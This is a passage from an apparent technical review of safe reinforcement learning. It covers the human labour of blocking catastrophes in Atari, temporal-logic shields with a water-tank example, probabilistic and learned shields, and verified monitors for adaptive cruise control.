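Here t is the time the person needs for each observation, ρ (rho) is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of attempted catastrophes the classifier needs as examples. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours.

The value of ρ was low because an untrained learner often moves into the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames the learner had mostly stopped doing so, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with a learner that already behaved this well, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or 111 days without a break. A verifier therefore takes longer to train when the learner is safer. The researchers suggest, among other things, beginning with a learner that seeks out catastrophes while a person is there to block them.

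Labour also grows with the length of training if some catastrophes become possible only late in a game. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player can die by walking off a ledge, algorithms of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimated that watching those frames would take at least a year. At the Pong rate of 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take about two and a half years.

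The classifier saved much of this labour in Space Invaders. The 2018 version compares the 4 hours spent labelling about 40,000 frames with 125 hours for supervising all 5 million frames of training. At the same pace, 5 million frames would take 500 hours. The 125-hour figure is correct if the person has to judge only one frame in four, which fits a learner that repeated each action for four frames.

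N is an input to the formula, but more varied catastrophes require more examples. That 120 examples were enough for Pong is weak evidence of how many are needed for a task such as driving, where accidents can happen in many ways.

The estimates for long training runs are now out of date for many Atari games. *Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark that allows only 100,000 steps per game, and one of the purely online learners it compares reaches the maximum score in Pong within that limit. At 0.8 seconds per step, a person could watch the whole run in about 22 hours and would not need a classifier during training.

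Another way to save labour is for the learner to ask for help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that, even when some mistakes are permanent, the number of requests can grow more slowly than the length of training while the learner's average performance approaches that of the person it asks. The proof assumes that the learner can measure how similar two states are and that what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones.

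The guarantee becomes weak when describing a state takes many numbers, and an Atari screen contains thousands. With n numbers, the bound on the learner's total shortfall grows as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)), where T is the length of training. For n = 10, training ten times as long lowers the bound on the average shortfall per step by only about 10%.

### Blocking during training in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments again find fewer violations with blocking than with penalties. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated vehicle to choose among short manoeuvres, such as driving to the next junction. A safety critic estimates the probability that the whole manoeuvre will be safe. If each of three steps is safe with probability 0.9, the estimate is 0.9³, or about 0.73. The system multiplies the learner's probability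 of choosing each manoeuvre by this estimate and rescales the results to add up to 1. Two equally likely manoeuvres with estimates of 0.9 and 0.1 would then be chosen with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so dangerous choices become rarer but are still possible.

On a map where the vehicle sometimes repeated its previous move regardless of the action chosen, a critic trained in advance led to 99% fewer violations than a penalty. A critic trained alongside the policy led to only 79% fewer, because at first it could not identify dangerous manoeuvres. On a larger map, the penalised learner caused few violations but never learned to reach the goal. Unlike the Atari classifier, the critic did not have to learn what counts as unsafe, because the researchers supplied noise-free sensors and correct rules for single steps. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*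 (2026) describes a verifier that learns from data the learner collects during training, and reports a trade-off between safety and exploration.

Cai and colleagues compared a rule-based guard that uses projection with a learned classifier on Atari games. In Seaquest, the median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps with the guard and 4,156 with the classifier. A guard that enforces its rules at every step should allow no violations, so either the rules did not cover every violation counted in the test or the test ran without the guard. The guard also keeps illegal actions out of the learning update, and this accounted for much of its benefit. When illegal actions were left in the update, the average score in Qbert fell from 17,464 to 13,478, about the same as with no guard.

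In robot training, people now often step in when the robot is safe but making no progress. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *UniIntervene* that most of the human effort goes into such attempts. Their system learns to detect and correct them. On five tasks with a real robot arm, it reduced the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6% and raised the success rate from 81% to 88%.

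Human corrections are also less reliable than the Atari labels were. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and tended to step in when it stalled. Their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. Judging whether a paddle is about to cross a line is much easier than choosing the best movement for a robot arm.

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, reduced the human share further, to 0.77% of steps, compared with 54% for a method that relies on a person for all corrections. Their system chooses between the learner and two automatic helpers, and regularly withholds help for a while to check how well the learner performs alone. Much of the reduction comes from the helpers doing work that a person did before.

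The intervention rate is also a poor measure of labour. The Atari formula for human labour counts every frame the person watches, including those where they do nothing. Lin and colleagues keep a person ready to take over for safety, so somebody still has to watch the robot. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) compares two ways of deciding when a person should step in, the operator's own judgement and a learned system that requests help, and concludes that nobody has shown that either catches every unsafe state.

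## Shields built from temporal logic

Saunders and colleagues limited their Atari experiments to catastrophes that a single action could still prevent at the last moment. Many dangers can't be prevented that late, so a verifier has to identify which earlier actions would make a violation unavoidable. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) showed how to do this before training starts, using a written safety rule and a simple model of the environment. They called the resulting verifier a shield.

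### A tank that must not overflow or run dry

Their running example is a 100-litre hot water tank. Once a second, a controller decides whether an inflow valve is open or closed. The valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second when open and nothing when closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second, whatever the controller does. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows in advance. The learner must find out which levels save energy.

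The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds. Alshiekh and colleagues write these rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. In the table, G means "at every step", X means "at the next step", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then".

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G (level > 0) | The tank never runs dry |
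| G (level < 100) | The tank never overflows |
| G ((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)) | A valve that closes stays closed for two more steps |
| G ((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)) | A valve that opens stays open for two more steps |

A standard procedure turns the formulas into an automaton, a small machine that reads the run step by step and stores only what the rules require. Here it stores the valve's position and how much longer the valve must stay there. The step counter in the gearbox example serves the same purpose.

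The model of the tank can be very simple. It leaves out the heater and energy use because no safety rule mentions them. It describes only how the level can change in one second, which is a rise of 0 to 2 litres with the valve open and a fall of 0 to 1 litre with the valve closed. It contains no probabilities, but it has to include every change in level that could occur in the real tank.

### Working backwards from a violation

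Alshiekh and colleagues combine the automaton and the model into a two-player game. In each round, the environment chooses the next observation from those the model allows, and the controller then chooses an action. The controller loses if it ever breaks a rule. Treating the environment as an opponent ensures that the result covers the worst case.

The game for the tank has 602 states. This is consistent with six valve conditions (open or closed, with zero, one or two seconds left to wait) at each of 100 water levels, plus one state for a broken rule and one for behaviour that the model excludes.

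The winning region is the set of states from which the controller can always avoid breaking a rule, whatever the environment does. To find it, the algorithm starts with all the states in which no rule has been broken. It then removes every state where each available action could lead out of the set, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove.

If the tank's valve has to stay open for one more second, the water could rise by 2 litres, so the current level must be at most 97 litres to stay below 100. For two more seconds, the limit is 95. The lower limits for a closed valve are calculated the same way, using the 1 litre per second that the tank could lose.

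| Seconds the valve still has to stay in position | Highest safe level, valve open | Lowest safe level, valve closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 litres | 2 litres |
| 2 | 95 litres | 3 litres |
| 3 (at the moment of switching) | 93 litres | 4 litres |

The last row contains the limits that Alshiekh and colleagues give for the finished shield. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, and when the level gets too low, it keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres. In general, the shield allows every action that is certain to lead to another state in the winning region.

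If the learner opens the valve at 94 litres without a shield, a violation detector reports nothing, because the level and the command are both legal. The level may then reach 96 litres after one second, 98 after two and 100 after three. The detector reports a violation at 100 litres, but by then the tank has overflowed.

An interceptor that checks only whether the next action breaks a rule would fail too. It would let the valve open at 94 litres, and two seconds later it would have no legal action left. Leaving the valve open could make the tank overflow, and closing it would break the three-second rule. The gearbox rules on engine speed and frequent shifting could also leave the interceptor with no legal action. A shield prevents this by blocking the earlier actions that lead to such situations.

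Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model and the observations so far, the action could lead to a violation no matter what the learner did afterwards.

The model determines how much this minimum allows. If the real inflow never exceeded 1 litre per second, opening the valve at 96 litres would be safe, but a shield built for 2 litres per second would still forbid it. If the inflow could reach 3 litres per second, the shield would allow the valve to open at 93 litres and the level could rise to 102. The guarantee does not cover that overflow, because any behaviour outside the model counts as a win for the controller in the game.

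### Masking and correction

A shield can work as a mask, which removes unsafe actions before the learner chooses, or as an interceptor, which corrects the learner's choice. At 95 litres with the valve closed, the mask leaves only "close", so the learner has to be able to choose from a list of actions that changes from step to step.

A corrector lets the learner propose "open" at 95 litres and executes "close" instead. A corrector also works for a controller that has finished training and cannot take a list of safe actions as input. In the basic version, the replacement is an arbitrary safe action that the designer fixes in advance.

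An arbitrary replacement is good enough for a valve with two positions, but a vehicle with eight possible headings may have several safe ones, some much better than others. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the learner submit a ranking of several actions. The shield executes the first safe action in the ranking and picks an unranked one only if every ranked action is unsafe. This lets it follow the learner's preferences without access to its value estimates.

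After a correction, the learner updates its estimate for the executed action with the reward it received. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways of treating the rejected proposal:

- The learner can credit the proposal with the same reward, which gives it no reason to stop proposing "open" at 95 litres.
- The learner can record a punishment, a negative number, in place of the reward. It then learns that the proposal is bad without ever flooding the tank.

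The shield has to stay in place after training in both cases. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that even with a punishment, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions. One reason is that the punishment may be too small. Suppose that keeping the valve closed in some state earns a reward of −5 because of the energy it uses, and that the punishment is −1. Proposing "open" then looks 4 points better than proposing "close", although both proposals have the same effect on the tank.

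Rankings can also speed up learning, because the learner can update several estimates after one step. If it ranks three actions and all are unsafe, it can update those three and the one the shield executed.

To show that learning still converges, Alshiekh and colleagues treat the shield as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues later did. One of the two conditions of their argument is that the learner can see the shield's state, which for the tank includes how much longer the valve must stay in position. Without the three-second rule, the learner would need to see only the water level.

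The other condition applies when a ranking contains no safe action. The shield must then choose the replacement with probabilities that may depend on the state and the ranking but must not change over time.

### Results in grids, a car, a game and the tank

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on five tasks. Computing the shield took two seconds or less on a desktop computer in the tasks for which they report a time.

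| Task | Safety rules | Learner | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9 × 9 grid | No crashes, and no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | Q-learning | 2 seconds |
| Robot in a 15 × 9 grid | No crashes into walls or a moving opponent | Q-learning | 0.6 seconds |
| Car driving around a block | No crashes into walls | Deep Q-network | 2 seconds |
| The Atari game Seaquest | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not without divers while there is enough oxygen | Deep Q-network | Not given |
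| Water tank | The four formulas above | Q-learning and Sarsa | Under 1 second |

The shielded car never crashed, but the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded Seaquest player broke neither rule. In the grids, only the unshielded learners ever had negative total rewards.

A safety model can leave out a lot of detail. In the car example, the shield used only which walls were less than 60 pixels away, not the car's exact position or heading. At each step, the car moved 3 pixels and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. If it drove straight at a wall, it would need 12 steps to turn parallel to it and would get a little over 20 pixels closer, so a warning at 60 pixels leaves enough room.

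The shields' effect on learning varied. In the water tank, every learner reached an optimal policy, but the shielded ones did so much sooner. The shielded car also learned faster. In Seaquest, where the shield replaced unsafe actions and otherwise treated the learner as a black box, performance did not change.

In the larger grid, only the learner that ranked three actions and received no punishment found the best path. The others, which proposed one action at a time or received punishments, settled on worse paths. Part of the gain from rankings probably comes from the extra updates, which are unrelated to safety. The shields for the grids used exact models, so these results cannot show what happens when a model is wrong.

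### What a monitor can enforce

Computer security researchers had already asked which rules a monitor can enforce. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, analysed monitors that watch a program run and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor can use only the steps the program has taken so far, not what it will do next or might have done instead.

Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that meet three requirements:

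- It must be possible to judge each run by itself. A ban on leaking information fails this test, because detecting a leak requires comparing a run with other possible runs.
- A run that has broken the rule must stay in breach of it, whatever happens later.
- Every violation must show after a finite number of steps. "Every customer who pays is eventually served" fails here, because the service could always still come.

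"Send no messages after reading a file" meets all three. A monitor can enforce it by recording whether the program has read a file.

A monitor that can only halt the program still cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that no user may have to wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. Halting the program cannot enforce this rule because time keeps passing after the program stops. If the limit counts program steps instead of seconds, halting works.

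The water tank has the same problem. If a monitor halts the controller while the valve is closed, water keeps flowing out, and a tank with 50 litres in it could be dry in 50 seconds. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, refined Schneider's theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. In the tank, the monitor can prevent valve commands but can only observe the outflow.

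Schneider also considered replacing a forbidden step instead of halting the program, and concluded that only some rules allow a run to continue this way. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker extended this idea in 2005 with edit automata, monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. These monitors can enforce rules that halting cannot. Suppose customers must pay for whatever they take. If a monitor that can only halt the program allows "take", the run may end before the customer pays, but if it halts the program, it may stop an honest purchase. An edit automaton can hold back "take" until the customer pays and then release both actions.

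A shield also suppresses and inserts actions, but it cannot delay them. The tank needs a valve position every second, so the shield has to replace a blocked command immediately. The shield's advantage over Schneider's monitors is its model of the environment's future behaviour, which lets it block the opening of a valve three seconds before an overflow. Schneider excluded mechanisms with such information and left open how much more they could enforce. The shield still needs no information about what the learner will propose next.

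### Independence from the learner

Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that a shield depends only on the inputs and outputs it observes, the model and the safety rule, and is "independent of the intricate details of the underlying learning algorithm". Their conclusion is about safety, so it is compatible with van Wesel and Goodloe's warning about coupling, which also covers what the learner needs to learn well.

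The 2017 shield blocks "open" at 94 litres whether the proposal comes from a table, a neural network or a random choice. The experiments are consistent with this separation between safety and learning. In Seaquest, adding a shield to an unchanged learner kept it safe but did not improve learning. In the larger grid, the quality of the final path depended on the rankings and the punishment.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, suggest replacing a blocked action with the action with the lowest risk, the safe action with the highest learned value, or a fixed action such as braking. Only the second option requires access to the learner's estimates.

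In August 2026, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* stated that the action that replaces a blocked one depends on how the learner is implemented. This can be true even when the set of safe actions does not depend on the learner. The paper uses Q-learning, so the best permitted action can simply be read from the table of Q-values. A policy that outputs a single steering angle provides no alternative if that angle is blocked.

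### Shields for uncertain environments

The tank's shield can rule out violations completely because the controller always has an action that is certain to be safe. On an icy surface, any step might end in a fall, so a shield that allowed no risk would forbid all movement. Probabilistic shields therefore calculate each action's risk, which is the probability of eventually breaking the rule if the learner takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits actions whose risk is below a threshold. If there are none, Pranger and Könighofer's version permits those with the lowest risk.

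In a test on a grid with slippery tiles next to lava, the learner had a 10% chance of slipping sideways. With shield thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, it earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava. Without a shield, it also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

A threshold of this kind does not limit the total risk if the shield applies it separately at each step. A learner that takes an action with a 5% risk without a violation may immediately take another. After 20 such actions, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

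*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with a budget stored in the shield's memory. The budget starts as the total probability of a violation that the designer accepts, for example 10%. For each action, the learner has to divide the remaining budget among the possible outcomes so that the expected budget never grows. Suppose an action leads to a risky place with probability 0.3 and otherwise to a place where the learner can stay perfectly safe. The learner may give the risky place a budget of up to 33% and the safe place none, because 0.3 × 33% is about 10%.

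Their shield also works when the true probabilities are unknown. It estimates each one from samples, calculates a range that very likely contains the true value, and then assumes the worst values within those ranges.

The range matters most when an accident is rare. Suppose that somebody tries an action repeatedly without an accident. The simplest estimate of the risk is then zero, however few trials there were. The method that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use gives these upper limits for a single unknown probability at 95% confidence:

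| Trials without an accident | Simple estimate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 31% |
| 100 | 0% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.37% |

If the acceptable risk is 1%, a shield based on the simple estimate would permit the action after ten trials, but a robust shield would still block it after a hundred. In practice the limits are higher, because the 5% chance of error must cover all the model's probabilities together.

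Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their robust shield allows stays within the accepted risk, as long as the true probabilities lie within the estimated ranges. They compared robust shields with shields based on simple estimates on media streaming, a grid with bombs and the game Pacman, using 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. With small or moderate numbers of samples, the shields based on simple estimates often missed the safety target, although the learners earned high rewards. The robust shields met the target but were overcautious with few samples, and in one version of Pacman the data were at first too sparse to build a shield at all. With more samples, the rewards approached those earned with a shield built from the true probabilities. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, too few to measure a small risk precisely, so the proof is stronger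 evidence than the experiments.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues take the samples from a simulator, where an accident does no harm. On a real system, sampling every action in every state would mean taking the dangerous ones too.

Robots and vehicles also have continuous states, such as position and speed, which a designer can't list one by one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a learned statistical model of the motion and a backup controller. Its probabilistic guarantee assumes that small changes in the state or the command have limited effects, that the learned model's error estimates are well calibrated, and that a bell curve describes the uncertainty about future states well enough.

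### Learning the shield during training

If no simulator or earlier data exist, the system has to build its model from the learner's own experience. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the shield starts with the set of possible transitions but not their probabilities. Every 1,000 episodes, the system estimates the probabilities from the learner's records and computes a new shield.

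Early in training, estimates of an action's risk are very uncertain. Suppose the data put the risk between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper bound and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower bound and allows it. The robust shield can't distinguish an action that is known to be dangerous from one that the learner has hardly tried, so it can prevent the learner from ever collecting the data that would show an action to be harmless.

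In two of the five test tasks, learners that explored only within the shield missed better routes. The remedy is to let the learner's random exploration ignore the shield, but the shield then no longer blocks unsafe actions on those steps. With ε = 0.05, one step in 20 is a random choice from all actions, including those the shield would block, so about 99% of 100-step episodes contain at least one unshielded choice.

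One of the tasks rewards the learner for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions for the final policies:

| Shield | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Computed from the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Learned during training | 8.27 | 3.9% |

The learned shield was about as safe as the one that used the true probabilities, but the learner earned less than half as much reward with it. A longer lookahead reduced both unsafe episodes and reward. With a lookahead of 6 steps, 47.1% of episodes were unsafe and the reward was 24.61. With 200 steps, 1.5% were unsafe and the reward was 1.24.

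In a second task, the learner chooses between a safe road and a risky one with a higher reward, each 100 steps long. As with the valve at 94 litres, the decisive action comes long before anything goes wrong. Shields that looked at most 75 steps ahead let the learner take the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. With a lookahead of 100 steps, no episodes were unsafe.

Robust estimates did not always produce safer policies. In an aircraft task, the learner found an imperfect route early. The shield then rated that route as relatively safe because the learner had explored it more than the alternatives, and forced the learner to stay on it.

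Updating the shield more often did not reliably help. In a task where an ant has to get past a predator, updating every 250 episodes led to a reward of −10.74 with 9.7% of episodes unsafe, compared with a reward of 6.06 and 4.0% unsafe when updating every 2,000 episodes. Each new shield changes which actions are available, so the learner in effect has to adapt to a different environment. The 2017 convergence argument does not cover this case because it assumes a fixed shield.

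Learning the shield also weakens the claim that its guarantee is independent of the learner. The 2017 shield gives the same guarantee for any learner because a designer builds its model in advance. A learned shield depends on which states the learner has visited, so two learners in the same environment can get different shields and different levels of safety.

### Tools that build shields automatically

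Until recently, using a shield required expertise in formal methods and a lot of programming. Pranger and Könighofer reduce the programming with TempestPy, a Python library that works with Gymnasium. The user provides a model, a safety property and a risk threshold. The library calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and then applies the shield as a mask or a corrector.

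Pranger and Könighofer also provide small grid worlds for which the software writes the model automatically, so the model matches the environment by design. In one of them, an opponent patrols the grid, and the shield assumes that the opponent will make the worst possible moves. The shielded learner quickly learned to reach the goal and avoid the opponent, but the unshielded learner never found a way to avoid it reliably.

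For other environments, somebody still has to write the model, which Pranger and Könighofer say can take considerable effort and expertise. The user also has to write a function that maps each of the learner's observations to a state of the model. An error in this function could make the shield look up the risk for the wrong state, even if the model is correct. The current software stores every state of the model individually, which restricts it to small problems.

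## Proved monitors for cruise control when the model is wrong

A shield's guarantee does not cover behaviour outside its model, such as a tank that fills faster than expected. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) added a check that compares the model with the system's actual behaviour, and a rule for what happens when the two disagree. They called the method justified speculative control and tested it on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to that of the car in front.

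### Two monitors from one proof

An engineer first describes the system as a short program with two parts. The control part lists the available actions and the condition each must meet. The motion part contains the differential equations that govern the car until the next decision. A theorem prover called KeYmaera X then checks a proof of a statement with this form:

starting condition → [(control; motion)*] safe

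The asterisk means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". For cruise control, the statement means that the cars never collide as long as every action meets its condition. The proof treats speeds and distances as continuous quantities, whereas the tank's shield needed a finite list of states. The proof does not show which permitted action is best, so the learner still has to find it by trial and error.

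A tool called ModelPlex derives two monitors from the program. Both are plain arithmetic formulas, so a computer can evaluate them quickly while the car is driving.

- The controller monitor takes the current state and an action. It returns true if the control part permits that action in that state.
- The model monitor takes the previous state, the action and the new state. It returns true if the control part permitted the action and the equations can account for the change.

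The learner chooses only from the actions that pass the controller monitor, which therefore works as a mask.

### A braking example

Fulton and Platzer's model describes the two cars by the gap between them and the rate at which it changes. The car behind can brake at a fixed rate, accelerate at a fixed rate, or keep its speed relative to the car in front. The model always permits braking. It permits accelerating only if the car could still avoid a collision by braking from the next decision onwards. Let v be the closing speed, a the acceleration, d the deceleration and T the time between decisions. The gap must then be at least

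vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2d)

The first two terms are the distance the car gains on the one in front before the next decision. The last term is the further distance it gains while braking until the closing speed is zero.

Suppose the car in front drives at a constant 20 metres per second and the gap is 25 metres. The car behind decides once a second, brakes at 5 m/s² and accelerates at 2 m/s².

| Speed of the car behind | Gap needed if it brakes now | Gap needed if it first accelerates for a second | Permitted at 25 metres |
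|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s | 2.5 metres | 10.9 metres | Braking and accelerating |
| 30 m/s | 10 metres | 25.4 metres | Braking only |

At 30 m/s, the car would gain 11 metres during the second of acceleration. It would then be closing at 12 m/s and need another 14.4 metres to brake. The monitor forbids accelerating because the gap is 40 centimetres too short.

Keeping a steady 30 m/s for one more second would also be safe, because it would require a gap of only 20 metres. The monitor still rejects it, because this model allows a constant relative speed only when the closing speed is zero.

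### When the model stops fitting

Before the learner chooses each action, the program applies the model monitor to the step that just ended. If the result is true, the learner must choose an action that passes the controller monitor. If it is false, the learner may choose any action.

Lifting the veto may help avoid a crash. Suppose a fault has reduced the car's braking to 1 m/s² and the learner can also steer. The car is travelling at 30 m/s, 25 metres behind the other, when it starts to brake. After one second, the model predicts a gap of 17.5 metres and a closing speed of 5 m/s, but the sensors measure 15.5 metres and 9 m/s. With such weak braking, the car needed an initial gap of 50 metres to avoid a collision, so if it only brakes, it will crash about two seconds later. Steering into an empty lane could prevent the crash. But if the monitor is based on a model of straight-line driving,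 its proof doesn't cover steering, so a permanent veto would block it.

Once the monitor lifts its veto, the learner might accelerate instead of steering. The monitor kept it from steering as long as the model fitted, so the learner has had little practice steering, and its estimate for that action may still be at its starting value.

Fulton and Platzer's safety theorem applies only if the model accurately describes the result of every permitted action. It doesn't cover a step whose result differs from the model, because the model monitor can detect the mismatch only afterwards.

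One step that fits the model restores the veto, but the guarantee may not hold, because the proof assumes that the car can still avoid a crash by braking. If the closing speed is 10 m/s and a disturbance cuts the gap from 11 metres to 9, the car can't stop in time, even if every later step fits the model.

Mitsch (2024), in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, describes a more conventional response, in which a monitor switches control to a fallback instead of relying on an unpractised learner. However, if the fallback's proof uses the model that just failed, the fallback has no guarantee either. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) filters actions with the same kind of proof but does not combine the filter with a model monitor.

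### The cruise-control experiments

Fulton and Platzer trained Q-learners with and without the monitors for 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 steps. They then ran each trained policy from 12,848 starting positions in which a crash was avoidable. In a second test, the simulator moved the cars 2 units closer together on a random 5% of steps, a change the model did not allow for. The table gives the results after 100,000 training steps.

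| Test | Learner | Crashes | Loses the car in front | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Accurate model | Without monitors | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Random shifts | With monitors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Random shifts | Without monitors | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors prevented every crash when the model was accurate and nearly every crash when it was not. Fulton and Platzer attribute the remaining crashes to the shifts. They also conclude that the monitored learner learned more efficiently, because it followed the car in front steadily from more starting positions than the unmonitored learner did. But it did so from under 4% of all starting positions. From the rest it braked too much and lost the car in front, so neither learner had learned to do the task well.

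In a third test, whenever the model did not fit, the learner earned more reward for getting closer to states that fit the model. Crashes fell from 3 to 2 with shifts on 5% of steps, from 18 to 16 with shifts on 25%, and from 41 to 34 with shifts on 50%. These differences are small and could be due to chance.

None of these tests shows whether lifting the veto helps, because none includes a learner whose veto stayed in place. The task is also poorly suited to testing this, because the car can't steer and the monitor always permits braking, which is the best way to avoid a crash even after a shift. So lifting the veto only adds actions that bring the cars closer together.

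### Several candidate models

If designers know how a model might be wrong, they can prove safety for several versions of it in advance. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) start with a set of such models and permit an action only if it is safe under every model in the set. After each step, their program discards any model that doesn't fit what happened. If one of the original models is accurate, the program never discards it, and the system stays safe.

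Suppose the designer of the cruise control isn't sure the car responds fully to its commands. One model assumes the full 5 m/s² of braking and 2 m/s² of acceleration, and the other assumes half of each. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the first permits accelerating at gaps of at least 25.4 metres and the second at gaps of at least 34.7 metres. At 30 metres, the learner has to brake because the second model doesn't permit accelerating. After a second of braking, the first model predicts a closing speed of 5 m/s and the second 7.5 m/s. If the car measures 5 m/s, the program drops the second model, and the less restrictive limit applies from then on.

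Adding candidate models makes it more likely that one is right, but leaves fewer actions that all of them permit. Fulton and Platzer therefore have the learner use some of its steps for experiments, which are actions that every model considers safe but whose results the models predict differently. If such an experiment is available in every state for each wrong model, the probability that the wrong models remain approaches zero.

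The test multiplied the car's acceleration and braking by an unknown factor that stayed the same within an episode but could change between episodes. Over 1,000 episodes of up to 100 steps, the learner with several models earned more reward than justified speculative control and never crashed, while justified speculative control crashed 204 times. This is a harder test of a lifted veto than the random shifts, because a factor other than 1 contradicts the single model almost every time the car brakes or accelerates. The learner with one model would therefore have been free to choose any action on most of the steps that followed.

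The guarantee now depends on the list of candidate models. If the measured closing speed in the example were 6 m/s, neither model would fit and the program would discard both. With no models left, the published algorithm permits every action, just as justified speculative control does. It also never restores a discarded model, so it could not veto any action for the rest of that task.

### Tightening the bounds or rewriting the rules

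A short list of models works poorly for a quantity that can take any value, such as the slope of a track. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), Feng, Zhu and colleagues replace the list with bounds, and their proof covers every value within them. Their simplest example is a train that must stop before a fixed point, with the same condition for accelerating as in the car example. At first the bounds are wide and the shield is restrictive, but as measurements narrow the bounds, the shield permits more actions.

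Measurements contain noise, so every narrower bound has some probability of being wrong. The designer limits the total probability of error, for example to 0.001, and each new bound uses up part of that limit. Once the limit is reached, the bounds stop narrowing and the guarantee remains valid. The learner can help decide which measurements to combine, but it can't see their values before choosing. Otherwise it could pick the readings that happen to suggest a gentle slope.

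Feng and colleagues compared this shield with one whose bounds never change and with no shield. The table shows average returns after training.

| Task | No shield | Fixed bounds | Narrowing bounds | Training crashes without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train crossing the same hill repeatedly | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on irregular tracks, little sensor noise | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
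| Train on regular tracks, more sensor noise | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge in the dark | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

No shielded learner crashed, and the shield added at most 15% to the training time. The gap between the two shields is the performance lost to caution about an unknown quantity, and narrowing the bounds recovered much of it in every task. The effect was clearest for the robot, which learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and walk along the bank until it saw the bridge, but with fixed bounds never learned to cross.

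The real system must still lie within the original bounds. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) deals with assumptions that turn out to be altogether false. In one of its tests, a controller must pump water out of a mine when the level is high but switch the pump off when there is methane, which could explode. The original model assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the two rules conflict and no legal action is left.

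Their system detects the broken assumption, pauses the learner, rewrites the rules and builds a new shield. In the mine, the new rule requires pumping at high water only if there is no methane. One comparison shield let the learner's action through whenever no legal action was left, which is close to having no shield in those cases. Both shields satisfied the rules in every training run. When high water and methane could occur together, the comparison shield never met the new rules and the repaired shield always did. Their rewards were about the same (−747 and −765, respectively).

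They also changed the Atari game Seaquest so that the submarine's oxygen ran out twice as fast below a certain level. The original shield then failed in every test game, but the repaired one kept the submarine supplied with oxygen in all of them.

The repaired shield's perfect record is against weaker rules, which no longer require the mine controller to pump whenever the water is high. Pausing for a repair is also easier in a simulation than on a road, where a car at 30 m/s would travel 30 metres during a one-second repair. Georgescu and colleagues warn that repairs can become slow when the rules are long or have to change often.

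### A fallback that improves with the learner

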